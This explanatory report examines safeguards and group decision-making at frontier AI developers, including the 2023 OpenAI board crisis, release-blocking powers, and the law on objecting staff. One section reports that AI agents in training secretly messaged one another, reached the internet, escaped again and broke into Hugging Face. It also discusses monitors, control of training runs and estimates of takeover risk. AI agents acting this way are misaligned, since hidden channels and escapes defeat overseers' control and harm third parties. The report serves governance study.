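Requiring a second person's consent may add little protection if people wrongly believe that someone else has checked the facts. In 1994, two American fighter pilots shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The lead pilot thought the helicopters were Iraqi and asked his wingman to confirm it. The wingman replied only that he could see two helicopters, and the lead pilot took that as agreement. Similarly, a vice president could approve a nuclear strike because the lawyers had called it legal,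 while the lawyers assumed that somebody else had checked the intelligence. Asking each person to state what they have personally verified would make this mistake less likely.

People use a safeguard as a reason to take more risk, and this danger is the easiest to overlook. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, engineers had seen damage to the rubber rings that sealed its booster rockets. Managers took comfort from the backup ring in each joint, but cold weather stiffened both rings. A president who trusted a second official to catch mistakes might feel safer making nuclear threats or raising the alert level. Nobody has measured whether leaders do this.

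Sagan had described related problems in the American nuclear force in his earlier book, *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The Air Force kept a bomber circling near its warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so that the crew could report whether a sudden loss of contact meant an attack. In 1968 a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs on this mission crashed a few miles from the base. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off without causing a nuclear explosion. A nuclear explosion could have destroyed the radar and looked very much like the attack that the bomber was there to rule out.

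These cases show that safeguards can backfire, but not how often they do. Sagan chose them to illustrate the problem, and nobody keeps a matching list of accidents that a second person prevented. The cases are a reason to check how people behave after a safeguard is in place, but not to do without one.

People under pressure may also bypass the requirement for a second person's consent. In October 1962 the Air Force was rushing its first Minuteman missiles into service in Montana. A launch was supposed to need votes from two control centres, but only one was ready, so officers rigged the equipment so they could launch from that one. Blair later wrote that the Air Force kept the missiles' unlocking codes at all zeros until 1977 so that nothing would delay a launch, which the Air Force denies. Whoever is responsible for acting quickly should therefore not be able to switch off the requirement.

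## Preventing deadlock and splits among leaders

People who must agree before a group acts may take too long, never agree, or quarrel until some leave. Delay, deadlock and splits have different causes and need different remedies, though critics of built-in disagreement often treat them as one danger.

| Problem | What happens | Early signs |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The group decides later than it should have | Members ask for more information without saying what would change their minds |
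| Deadlock | No option gets the required consent, so the existing policy continues | Members reject an option they admit is better than the existing policy |
| Split | Members remove one another, resign or found a rival | Arguments turn to who is in charge, and some members meet without the others |

The early signs come from the cases and studies below, and nobody has tested how well these signs predict trouble. Delay is usually the least serious of these problems for a body that can wait. In the interest-rate experiments, groups needed no more data than individuals did before acting.

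### When disagreement turns personal

Psychologists who study teams distinguish disagreement about the task from personal conflict. Some also measure process conflict (over who should do what) and status conflict (over who ranks above whom). Researchers typically ask team members how much of each type they have experienced and compare the answers with the team's performance.

De Dreu and Weingart pooled 30 studies and found that teams performed worse when they had more task disagreement or more personal conflict, although many researchers had expected task disagreement to help. In a larger analysis, reported in *The paradox of intragroup conflict* (De Wit, 2013), De Wit, Lindred Greer and Karen Jehn found almost no link between task disagreement and performance. Yuan, Yin and Sun pooled 268 samples in *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited* and again found that teams with more task disagreement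 performed worse, but the link was much weaker than De Dreu and Weingart had found.

| Correlation with team performance | Task | Personal | Process | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Dreu and Weingart | −0.23 | −0.22 | Not measured | Not measured |
| De Wit | −0.01 | −0.16 | −0.15 | Not measured |
| Yuan and colleagues | −0.09 | −0.28 | −0.33 | −0.38 |

The average correlation of −0.09 for task disagreement accounts for less than 1% of the variation in performance, while status conflict accounts for about 14%. Yuan and colleagues estimate that the true correlation for task disagreement lies between −0.48 and 0.30 in 80% of settings, so the average is a poor guide to any particular team.

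Poor performance may also cause teams to quarrel. The correlation between task disagreement and performance was more negative when members rated their own team's performance, and when researchers measured conflict and performance at the same time. Some of the apparent harm may therefore come from unhappy teams answering every question negatively.

Task disagreement did the most harm when it came with personal conflict. In De Dreu and Weingart's analysis, the correlation between task disagreement and performance was −0.35 in studies where the two kinds of conflict were closely linked and −0.10 where they were not. Across 73 studies that de Wit pooled, task disagreement and personal conflict had a correlation of 0.54. One explanation is that people take criticism of their opinions as criticism of their competence. Most of these studies show only that the two kinds of conflict occur together,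 not that one turned into the other.

De Wit found a slightly positive correlation between task disagreement and performance in top management teams (0.09), compared with −0.21 in teams lower down. This is the most encouraging result for a leadership body, but the estimate for top teams was not clearly different from zero, and Yuan and colleagues found no noticeable difference between top teams and others in their larger sample.

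Even useful disagreement may damage trust. In the 16 studies that measured both, task disagreement had a correlation of −0.45 with trust, and process conflict, such as disputes over who is responsible for what, had a stronger negative correlation. The virus laboratory should therefore settle who inspects the filters, and who can overrule the inspector, before anyone finds a leak. Otherwise an argument about air pressure can easily become an argument about whether the engineer has the right to interfere.

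### Why directors may keep a chief executive they all dislike

A board can deadlock even if its members get on well and agree that the existing policy is the worst one available. *Deadlock on the Board* (Donaldson, Malenko and Piacentino, 2020) explains this with a mathematical model in which directors vote repeatedly on whether to replace an existing policy or chief executive. Each director considers how today's decision will affect what the others accept later.

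Suppose a board consists of an engineer and a banker, who must both agree to replace the chief executive. Both think the current chief executive is worth 0 points a year. The only candidate this year is a financier, worth 6 points a year to the banker and 2 to the engineer. Next year the financier will be gone, but a scientist may be available, worth 6 to the engineer and 2 to the banker. Both directors leave after next year.

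If they appoint the financier now, the banker will refuse to replace him with the scientist next year. The engineer therefore gets 2 points each year, or 4 in total. If she blocks the financier, she gets nothing this year. But if the scientist becomes available, the banker will accept him, since 2 points are better than none, and the engineer will get 6. She therefore gets more points on average by blocking the financier if the scientist has more than a two-thirds chance of becoming available.

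The engineer considers the current chief executive worthless and would rather have the financier, but she votes to keep the chief executive because that gives her a stronger position next year. Donaldson and colleagues summarised the problem as "the fear of deadlock begets deadlock" in an early version of the paper.

If the engineer valued the financier at 3 points or more, she would never gain by blocking him. She would also accept him if she were leaving the board this year. This fits the paper's general finding that diversity and long tenure can make deadlock worse. A chief executive can exploit this by appointing directors, even some who are biased against him, who will never agree on a successor.

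The best-known example is Uber, which spent months without a chief executive in the summer of 2017. According to Columbia Business School's *The Key to Solving Deadlocked Boards*, one leading candidate, Meg Whitman, withdrew because she thought the board was too divided to make progress. This fits the model, but ordinary hostility among Uber's directors could also explain the deadlock.

When a decision could lead to catastrophe, keeping things as they are is often the safe choice, so this kind of deadlock may do little harm. It is more dangerous when the group is choosing a safeguard. A member of the virus laboratory's committee might block a modest repair to the filters because she fears her colleagues would then never pay for the complete replacement she wants. The laboratory would keep using the unrepaired filters, which are worse than either repaired or new ones.

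### OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive

In November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, easily reached a decision to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. Four of the six members supported the dismissal, and Altman was back within five days. Much of the detail about these events comes from testimony in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI founder, who accused the company of abandoning its charitable mission.

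A nonprofit controlled the company, and a majority of its directors could dismiss the chief executive or remove another director. Besides Altman, the board included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Neither employees nor investors could vote the directors out. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board.

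The directors had considerable formal power but limited information. Toner said in an interview that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She also said Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund and had given them inaccurate information about safety procedures. McCauley testified that they had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (Piedmont Exedra). Altman disputed this at the trial, blaming miscommunication and a breakdown in trust.

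Two senior executives supplied much of the missing information. Sutskever sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. Most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever used a disappearing email and did not send the memo to Altman, who he thought would make the discussions "disappear".

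This secrecy made the evidence harder to check. Sutskever testified that he had not spoken to several people whose experiences the memo described and had relied on what Murati told him. The directors heard complaints from both executives, but some of Sutskever's came from Murati, so the two accounts were not fully independent. Murati's account may still have been accurate. She stood by her criticisms at the trial, and she had put some of them to Altman in writing more than a year before the dismissal.

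The group already showed signs of a split. Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had been waiting for a time when most of the board was not obviously friendly to Altman. Several directors then left in quick succession. In October 2023 Toner published a paper that criticised OpenAI and praised its rival Anthropic. She later said that Altman had lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. Sutskever, who would soon vote with her, testified that he had once supported her removal.

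### How the dismissal failed

| November 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 16 | Four directors sign the dismissal and make Murati interim chief executive |
| Friday 17 | They announce it, saying Altman was "not consistently candid", and remove Brockman from the board |
| Sunday 19 | After talks about Altman's return, they replace Murati with Emmett Shear, an outsider |
| Monday 20 | Employees threaten to leave for Microsoft, and Sutskever signs their letter |
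| Tuesday 21 | The directors agree to Altman's return and to a new board |

The directors' choice of successor failed almost immediately. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that Murati wanted the board to "legitimize" its decision before she would serve, while Toner thought Murati's own support would have legitimized it. Toner complained that Murati had never told her team how much she had contributed to the dismissal. Murati was the first to sign the employees' letter demanding Altman's return.

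More than 750 people signed it, nearly the whole company. Some may not have thought the dismissal was wrong. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety, testified that she had signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety. Employees also had money at stake, since investors were planning to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

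Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made the threat credible by offering to hire everyone. According to Sutskever, when executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner replied that its destruction could be consistent with its mission. That would make sense if closing a dangerous company stopped its work, but OpenAI's staff could have resumed theirs at Microsoft, which already supplied the computing power. The nonprofit's directors would have had no authority there, so by holding out they might have lost their influence without making anyone safer.

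The directors also faced legal pressure. Toner said a company lawyer had warned them they could be breaching their duties if OpenAI fell apart, which she took as an attempt at intimidation (Robison 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*). She replied that their duty was to the nonprofit's mission, not to the company's survival.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI published only a summary, in March 2024. According to the summary, the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety, and the directors had acted within their authority, but Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It also criticised the directors for acting quickly and for not warning important partners, investigating fully or letting Altman respond.

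That summary is not strong evidence about who was right, because outsiders cannot see what the investigators relied on. *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, kept the summary out of Musk's trial and barred OpenAI's witnesses from telling the jury about an independent investigation by a prominent firm. The judge said that this would require a "mini-trial on the investigation itself", but she did not find that the investigators were wrong. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026 and that the judge dismissed Musk's claims. The case was not about whether the board had been right to dismiss Altman.

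Some of the summary's criticisms were reasonable whatever Altman had done. Sutskever himself called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. The directors could have interviewed more witnesses, prepared a fuller public explanation and made sure that their interim chief executive would defend the decision. But each extra person they consulted could have told Altman, and they had reason to think he would resist. They could have reduced this difficulty if, long before they suspected anyone, they had arranged for outside lawyers to investigate complaints confidentially and for a named deputy to take over.

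Even with better preparation, the board might have lost if nearly all the employees still preferred Altman and Microsoft still offered to hire them. A board's power to dismiss someone depends on whether other people will keep working for the organisation afterwards.

### From one company to two

Anthropic came from an earlier split at OpenAI. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left at the end of 2020 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues, and they founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei has said that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive and that it is better to pursue one's own. Sutskever's memo described a struggle over authority in which Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, but Sutskever testified that he did not know precisely what conditions Amodei had set.

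After leaving OpenAI, the founders of Anthropic no longer had to persuade its leaders before trying a different approach to safety, but they lost whatever influence they had over its decisions. People who had disagreed within one company now lead two competing ones, and neither company needs the other's consent to release a model.

Splitting into two companies brings back the unilateralist's curse. If a panel of three reviewers deciding by majority vote wrongly approves 10.4% of dangerous requests, the chance that at least one of two such panels, working independently, approves a given dangerous request is 19.7%. Competition may also make both companies hurry. But a rival can show that a safety measure is practical, and employees who dislike one company's decisions can move to the other. Nobody can observe how OpenAI would have behaved if the group had stayed, so the overall effect on safety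 is unknown.

OpenAI and Anthropic discussed reuniting during the crisis of 2023. Sutskever testified that Anthropic's leaders joined a call about merging with OpenAI and taking over its leadership, and that the other directors were more supportive than he was. He said the talks ended very quickly because of practical obstacles. Toner publicly denied arranging the call and disputed his account of the directors' views, according to the Marketing AI Institute.

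### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it can prevent | How it can backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Casting vote for the chair | Deadlock when votes are tied | The chair gains power over close decisions |
| Deadline with a stated default | Delay, and uncertainty about what happens next | Members who like the default can simply wait |
| Staggered terms | One faction replacing everyone at once | A bad majority lasts longer |
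| Protected tenure | Executives removing their critics | Directors gain more from holding out |
| Agreed grounds for removal | Disputes over whether a dismissal is legitimate | People argue over whether the grounds apply |

A casting vote can make a group more likely to approve dangerous requests. Suppose the virus laboratory has four independent reviewers, each wrong 20% of the time, and refuses a request if they tie. It wrongly approves 2.7% of dangerous requests and wrongly refuses 18.1% of safe ones. If the chair, who is one of the four, can break ties, both figures become 10.4%, the same as for three reviewers deciding by majority, so the fourth reviewer does not improve accuracy. For irreversible actions, it is usually better to treat a tie as a refusal and keep the casting vote for decisions the group can revisit, such as appointments and budgets.

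Some American states let a court appoint a provisional director, a neutral outsider who can break a deadlock. This avoids giving the chair more power, but a court may take too long and may not find someone who understands the technical question.

A deadline makes delay visible but doesn't necessarily make people agree. In the example of the engineer and the banker, suppose a deputy worth 1 point a year to both takes over whenever they fail to appoint anyone. This makes deadlock less harmful but more likely, because the engineer now loses less by waiting. She blocks the financier if the scientist has more than a 40% chance of becoming available. Without the deputy, she would do so only if the chance were above 67%.

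A temporary decision works better here. If the board appoints the financier for one year, after which the post becomes vacant, the engineer gets 2 points now and can still insist on the scientist next year, so she no longer has a reason to block him. Similarly, the laboratory could approve the modest filter repair for six months, after which the laboratory must close unless the committee agrees on a permanent solution. This only works for steps that the laboratory can undo, because a temporary permit is no protection if the virus escapes on the first day.

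Staggered terms would have given OpenAI's directors some warning of when the balance of the board might change, but they would not have prevented the resignations that changed it in 2023. A rule that someone independent of both factions must fill any vacancy within, say, 60 days would have addressed that problem more directly.

Protecting directors' tenure is harder because research conflicts on how long terms should be. Donaldson and colleagues recommend shorter terms, because directors who will soon leave gain less by holding out, but the Chinese evidence on directors who hope for reappointment supports a single long term. A reasonable compromise is one non-renewable term of perhaps four or five years. During that term, the chief executive could not remove a director, and the other directors could do so only for specific misconduct. Disagreeing with the chief executive or publishing criticism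 of the company should not count as misconduct unless the rules clearly say so in advance.

The grounds for removing a chief executive should include failures that directors can check for themselves. Lying is serious but often hard to prove, and at OpenAI the two sides still disagree about whether it happened. Directors can much more easily establish that a chief executive launched a major product without telling the board, or failed to hand over a safety report by an agreed date. David Schizer, an expert whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, said that a nonprofit's board could not accept incomplete or unreliable information from its chief executive. A written rule could make that standard clear to employees and investors before a dispute begins.

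The board should still be able to dismiss a chief executive for other reasons, because otherwise he could do almost anything the rules failed to anticipate. In those cases it could first suspend him for two weeks while outside investigators hear from him and the witnesses. A suspension may be almost as disruptive as a dismissal, but it gives the directors time to check whether their information is right. A deputy who has agreed in advance to serve can run the company during the suspension.

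## Who can object to or block decisions at frontier AI developers

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are frontier AI developers, companies that train AI models at or near the current limit of capability. Each has published a policy on catastrophic risk, and at each company executives or other senior staff make the first decision about a dangerous model. The companies differ in whether anyone independent of those people can block their decisions, and in who chooses that person.

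| Company | Who approves a release | Who above them could block it | Who chooses the blockers | Known blocks or delays from outside management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Executives, advised by an internal safety group | A safety committee of the nonprofit that controls the company | The nonprofit's board | Two formal requests for delay |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer | The board | A trust can choose most of the directors | None public |
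| Google DeepMind | Internal review councils | The board of its parent, Alphabet | Shareholders, but two founders hold most of the votes | None public |
| Meta | Senior managers | The board | Mark Zuckerberg, who holds most of the votes | None public |
| xAI | Managers | The board of its parent, SpaceX | Elon Musk, who holds most of the votes | None public |

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

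Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. Under the May 2025 version, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer decided whether to go ahead. Before acting, they had to send the decision, the evidence behind it and any feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but they didn't need either body's consent.

The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can choose a majority of its directors. They could block a decision, but only through directors willing to overrule or replace the chief executive, which takes much longer than withholding a signature. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement.

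A developer can also change the policy itself. In February 2026, Anthropic narrowed its promise to pause training whenever safeguards fell behind. A rule is weaker than it first appears if executives can propose relaxing it and their own board can approve the change.

Under the 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the response plan for a model that reaches a warning threshold goes to internal councils for approval. The company's co-founder Shane Legg leads one of them, the AGI Safety Council. The members understand the models well, but they work for the company whose plans they review, and Google does not publish their votes.

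In its February 2025 Frontier AI Framework, Meta promised to withhold a model that reached its "high" risk threshold and to stop developing one that reached "critical". Senior managers judge whether a model has reached either threshold. xAI's 2025 framework makes named staff responsible for particular risks, but it creates no independent body that can refuse a release.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

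OpenAI's arrangements are the best documented, largely because two state attorneys general insisted on them. The company formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, six months after its directors tried and failed to remove Sam Altman. According to the company's announcement (OpenAI, 2024), the committee could only make recommendations, and Altman was a member. That September it became independent, without Altman and with a new chair, Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University.

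In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object in return for commitments from OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and the power to remove them. On safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. On paper, this addresses the risk that a board loyal to shareholders would accept far more danger than the public should.

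The committee, which belongs to the Foundation, can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. A contract is also supposed to give it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Its chair cannot sit on the company's board but may attend all the board's meetings. He receives everything the board regularly receives, plus anything else the board gets about safety.

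If a committee cannot reach a decision, a model stays unreleased when the company needs the committee's approval, but the release goes ahead when the committee has to order a halt. This could happen if one member were absent and the other four split two to two. The memorandum mentions both powers, but OpenAI has not published the contract, so outsiders cannot tell whether a deadlock would block a release or which decisions count as "safety and security".

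The committee is also the last step in a longer process. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, executives accept or reject the recommendations, and the committee oversees the result. The advisory group has no veto. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to comply with Californian and European law, commits the company to less. The company "may" consult outside experts, and it will present material changes to the committee "for oversight" rather than for consent.

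The committee depends on the company's staff for evidence, and it is unclear how strong that staff is. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, found no public sign that the Foundation has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The committee's members all serve part-time. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization". The coalition is a critic and may be inclined to notice weaknesses, but OpenAI could easily respond to this criticism by publishing the number of staff. People who must contest insiders' judgements need their own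 researchers, as the Bank of England's outside members do.

By the coalition's count, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. A director who has approved a release on one board is unlikely to lead the opposition to it on the other.

### Delays on record

Kolter testified in May 2026 that his committee had twice formally requested a delay, and that its requests for more data had delayed other models. He said he had met no pushback. His testimony is the only sworn public account of people outside management delaying a model at any of the five companies.

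OpenAI's committee has used its power to delay models, but the company has not disclosed which ones, for how long, or whether anyone fixed a problem in the meantime. The lack of pushback from executives could mean that they respect the committee or that it asked for little. The informal delays may matter more than the formal ones, because a company that expects hard questions has a reason to finish its tests before the meeting.

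The other known delays came from management. In July 2025 Altman postponed a model that anyone could download, because OpenAI wanted more safety tests before an irreversible release (The Decoder, *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025). In August 2026 OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model after finding that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities, and told the White House (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

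OpenAI went further that month, announcing in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the "critical" rating, the first the company had given any model, and set out stronger safeguards for the release.

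Anthropic did not pause in the same way. Both companies released some models to selected partners first and slowed the release of others, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

These decisions are evidence that executives will accept some delay when the danger is obvious. OpenAI described the burden on its research as great, and it expects the new monitoring to add about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. But its pause announcement does not mention the Safety and Security Committee, so it is not evidence that anyone could have forced a pause on unwilling executives.

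### Dangers that arise before release

OpenAI paused partly because of an incident involving a model it never intended to release. In May 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) found a way to leave one another messages during training and to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled a resulting outage in early July did not know about the agents' message board. They repaired the system, and tests of the models' hacking skills resumed.

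Within days, the agents escaped again and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own models until 20 July. Not For Private Gain adds that OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June and advised that stopping them "was not required".

A power to halt releases could not have prevented this. The committee's wider approval right may cover training and testing, since its remit includes model development, but it could not have refused a test on safety grounds if nobody had told it about the dangers. As in Israel before October 2023, the people who had the warning did not have the authority to act on it. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about the earlier escapes.

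Since the incident, OpenAI has expected staff to pause an activity when its monitoring system raises the most serious kind of alert, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Previously, a test continued until somebody decided it was dangerous enough to stop. The new default suits a laboratory that can restart a test later, but it works only if the monitor detects the problem and staff feel free to act. OpenAI has also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

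OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Opponents would then have a specific document to object to, but the requirement would not give anyone the power to reject it.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee, the clearest case of a frontier developer appointing a critic. Until 2021 Christiano led research at OpenAI on making AI systems behave as people intend, and he later evaluated models for the US government. The Foundation said its governance is stronger with "people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".

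Christiano is an authentic dissenter rather than a devil's advocate. When he joined OpenAI's board, he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three (Christiano, 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make this risk acceptable. He mainly fears that AI systems will soon do AI research themselves and improve too quickly for anyone to keep them under control.

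By November he was more worried. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel the risk of AI takeover over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He put the chance of AI far beyond human ability within that year at perhaps one in three unless the industry slowed down. He wanted companies to stop improving their training algorithms "right now" because their security was too weak to prevent theft. He thought better security would take months, possibly a year.

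These figures describe the whole industry over a year, so they don't show how he will vote. A single OpenAI release might add very little to the total, or might reduce it if the model helps defend computer systems. The figures do imply that he should demand strong evidence before approving the kind of internal research he fears most, which is also where the committee's power is least clear.

His formal power is modest. On the company's board he is only a non-voting observer, who can hear the discussion and object, though some news outlets, including Axios in *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board*, reported that he was joining both boards. He votes on the Foundation's board and on the committee, which had four members in late 2025 (Fortune, 2025). If all four stayed and the committee decides by majority, he needs two of them to agree with him.

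Christiano's seat may also be insecure. In 2023 a majority of the nonprofit's directors could remove a fellow director, and OpenAI has not announced a change to that rule. If it still holds, most of the directors who can remove Christiano, including Altman, also sit on the company's board.

Christiano's appointment may also satisfy one of OpenAI's promises to the attorneys general. OpenAI had until late October 2026 to have a second director, besides Kolter, who served only on the Foundation's board, as Christiano does. However, the memorandum refers to a "current" director, which could mean someone already serving when OpenAI signed it.

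People who see the appointment as a real check can point to his expertise and to the fact that he has continued to speak out. Others see it as co-option. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, argues that the board member undermines his warnings by staying on the board, and compares him to a film character who learns that his work will destroy humanity and keeps going to the office. Some AI safety researchers worry instead that critics become less candid once they are tied to OpenAI, while the company gains credibility from their presence.

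Christiano's board seat does not appear to have silenced him so far. Within ten weeks of taking it, he more than doubled his public estimate of the risk and called for a halt to work that OpenAI is doing. But OpenAI could let him speak, benefit from a reputation for tolerating dissent, and carry on with the work. He says he speaks as a private citizen and does not report the board's views, so outsiders cannot tell whether he has persuaded anyone. No public evidence shows that his vote has changed a decision.

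OpenAI's appointment of a critic also deprived the government of an expert evaluator. Christiano still advises the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models, but he now stays out of all its model evaluations and anything involving OpenAI.

### Control by one person

Some people would rather trust a founder than a committee, because a founder who fears catastrophe and controls most of the votes can stop a project quickly, without having to persuade colleagues or risk being dismissed by investors for losing money. For example, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so he could withhold a model without investors being able to remove him.

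The same control lets a founder go ahead when everyone else objects, so the company's conduct depends heavily on one person's character. Suppose half of all founders are cautious and would approve 5% of dangerous models, and half are bold and would approve 35%. A lone founder would approve 20% on average, while three people from the same pool, deciding independently by majority vote, would approve 10.4%. A committee of three bold people would approve 28%, but only one committee in eight would be all bold, while half of lone founders would be bold.

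A cautious founder, at 5%, is still safer than the average committee. The argument for founder control is therefore reasonable for someone who knows that the founder is cautious and is sure that the founder will not change or hand over control. The public rarely knows this. It also faces the unilateralist's curse. If five companies each had a single founder in control, the chance that all five founders were cautious would be about 3%.

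A founder's fear of catastrophe does not reliably predict what the founder will do. In March 2023 Elon Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and that July he launched his own AI company, xAI. He may have thought xAI would be safer than its rivals, but their founders can believe the same about their own companies.

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI centred on control. PBS reported his testimony that he had at first wanted a majority stake in the company and four of its seven board seats, and that new shareholders would later have diluted his control. OpenAI's lawyers argued that he had wanted the company for himself. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) described the question as whether either man could be trusted to put safety ahead of money and control. A company can avoid that question by letting its founder order a shutdown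 alone but not a restart, the same power as each of the virus laboratory's reviewers. This keeps the speed that the founder's supporters value.

### What the law requires

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is the main American protection for staff who object. It covers employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and it forbids companies from retaliating against them for reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and share those reports with officers and directors at least quarterly.

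The internal channel could give directors information that executives would rather withhold. But a quarter is a long time at the current pace. Only about six weeks passed between the first sighting of the agents' message board at OpenAI and the break-in at Hugging Face.

SB 53 does not require a company to let anyone block a model. Developers write their own safety plans and face penalties for breaking or lying about them. Tyler Johnston, whose watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law with its GPT-5.3-Codex model, told Fortune (2026) that the law requires little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice". The penalties for breaking a plan give companies a reason to promise less, which may help explain why OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is vaguer than the plan it wrote before the law existed.

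In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to go further than the law it had lobbied against a year earlier. One expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules might also hold back OpenAI's competitors. OpenAI may be motivated by safety, competitive advantage or both, and stricter rules could be worthwhile even if they benefit the company.

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission something closer to a veto. The Commission can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine it for refusing. But this power applies to what companies offer on the European market, so it would do little about a model that is dangerous while still inside an American laboratory.

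In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for evaluators inside laboratories and for government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

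In early December 2026, Congress had before it three major proposals that would let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. None of them is law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model, which amounts to a concurrence rule because both would have to agree. The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies.

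OpenAI's committee, like most outside directors, relies on what the company chooses to report. Resident evaluators would address this weakness because they could watch a test as it runs and talk to the people running it. They might also grow sympathetic to the staff they work beside, or hope to be hired by them, so the government would need to rotate them and pay them well. An evaluator who notices a danger would still need to reach someone who can stop the work that day. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, while Christiano sees a 10% risk of an AI takeover within 12 months.

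## A decision procedure for AI models that might cause catastrophe

Without waiting for Congress, an AI company could adopt a procedure for contesting its most dangerous decisions. NASA and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already give their engineers a formal way to object on safety grounds. Their experience suggests several useful steps and some pitfalls to avoid.

### NASA's formal dissent process

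In 2003 the space shuttle *Columbia* broke apart while returning to Earth, killing seven astronauts. Foam had struck its wing at launch, and managers had turned down engineers' requests for pictures of the damage. In *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, Roberto (2026), who researched the accident, recalls finding that NASA's culture made it hard for technical experts to dissent or share bad news.

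The accident's investigators recommended an independent technical authority with no responsibility for cost or schedule, and NASA adopted a version of this. *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023) reports that engineers and safety staff now have chains of command separate from project management.

Anyone who thinks a decision is seriously wrong can file a Formal Dissent through one of these chains. The two sides first agree on a description of their disagreement. Each then sets out the risks as it sees them, and a more senior manager decides. A dissenter who is still dissatisfied can appeal all the way to the head of NASA. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, an earlier guide, excludes dissents from anyone whose view is "I would not do it that way, but I can live with it".

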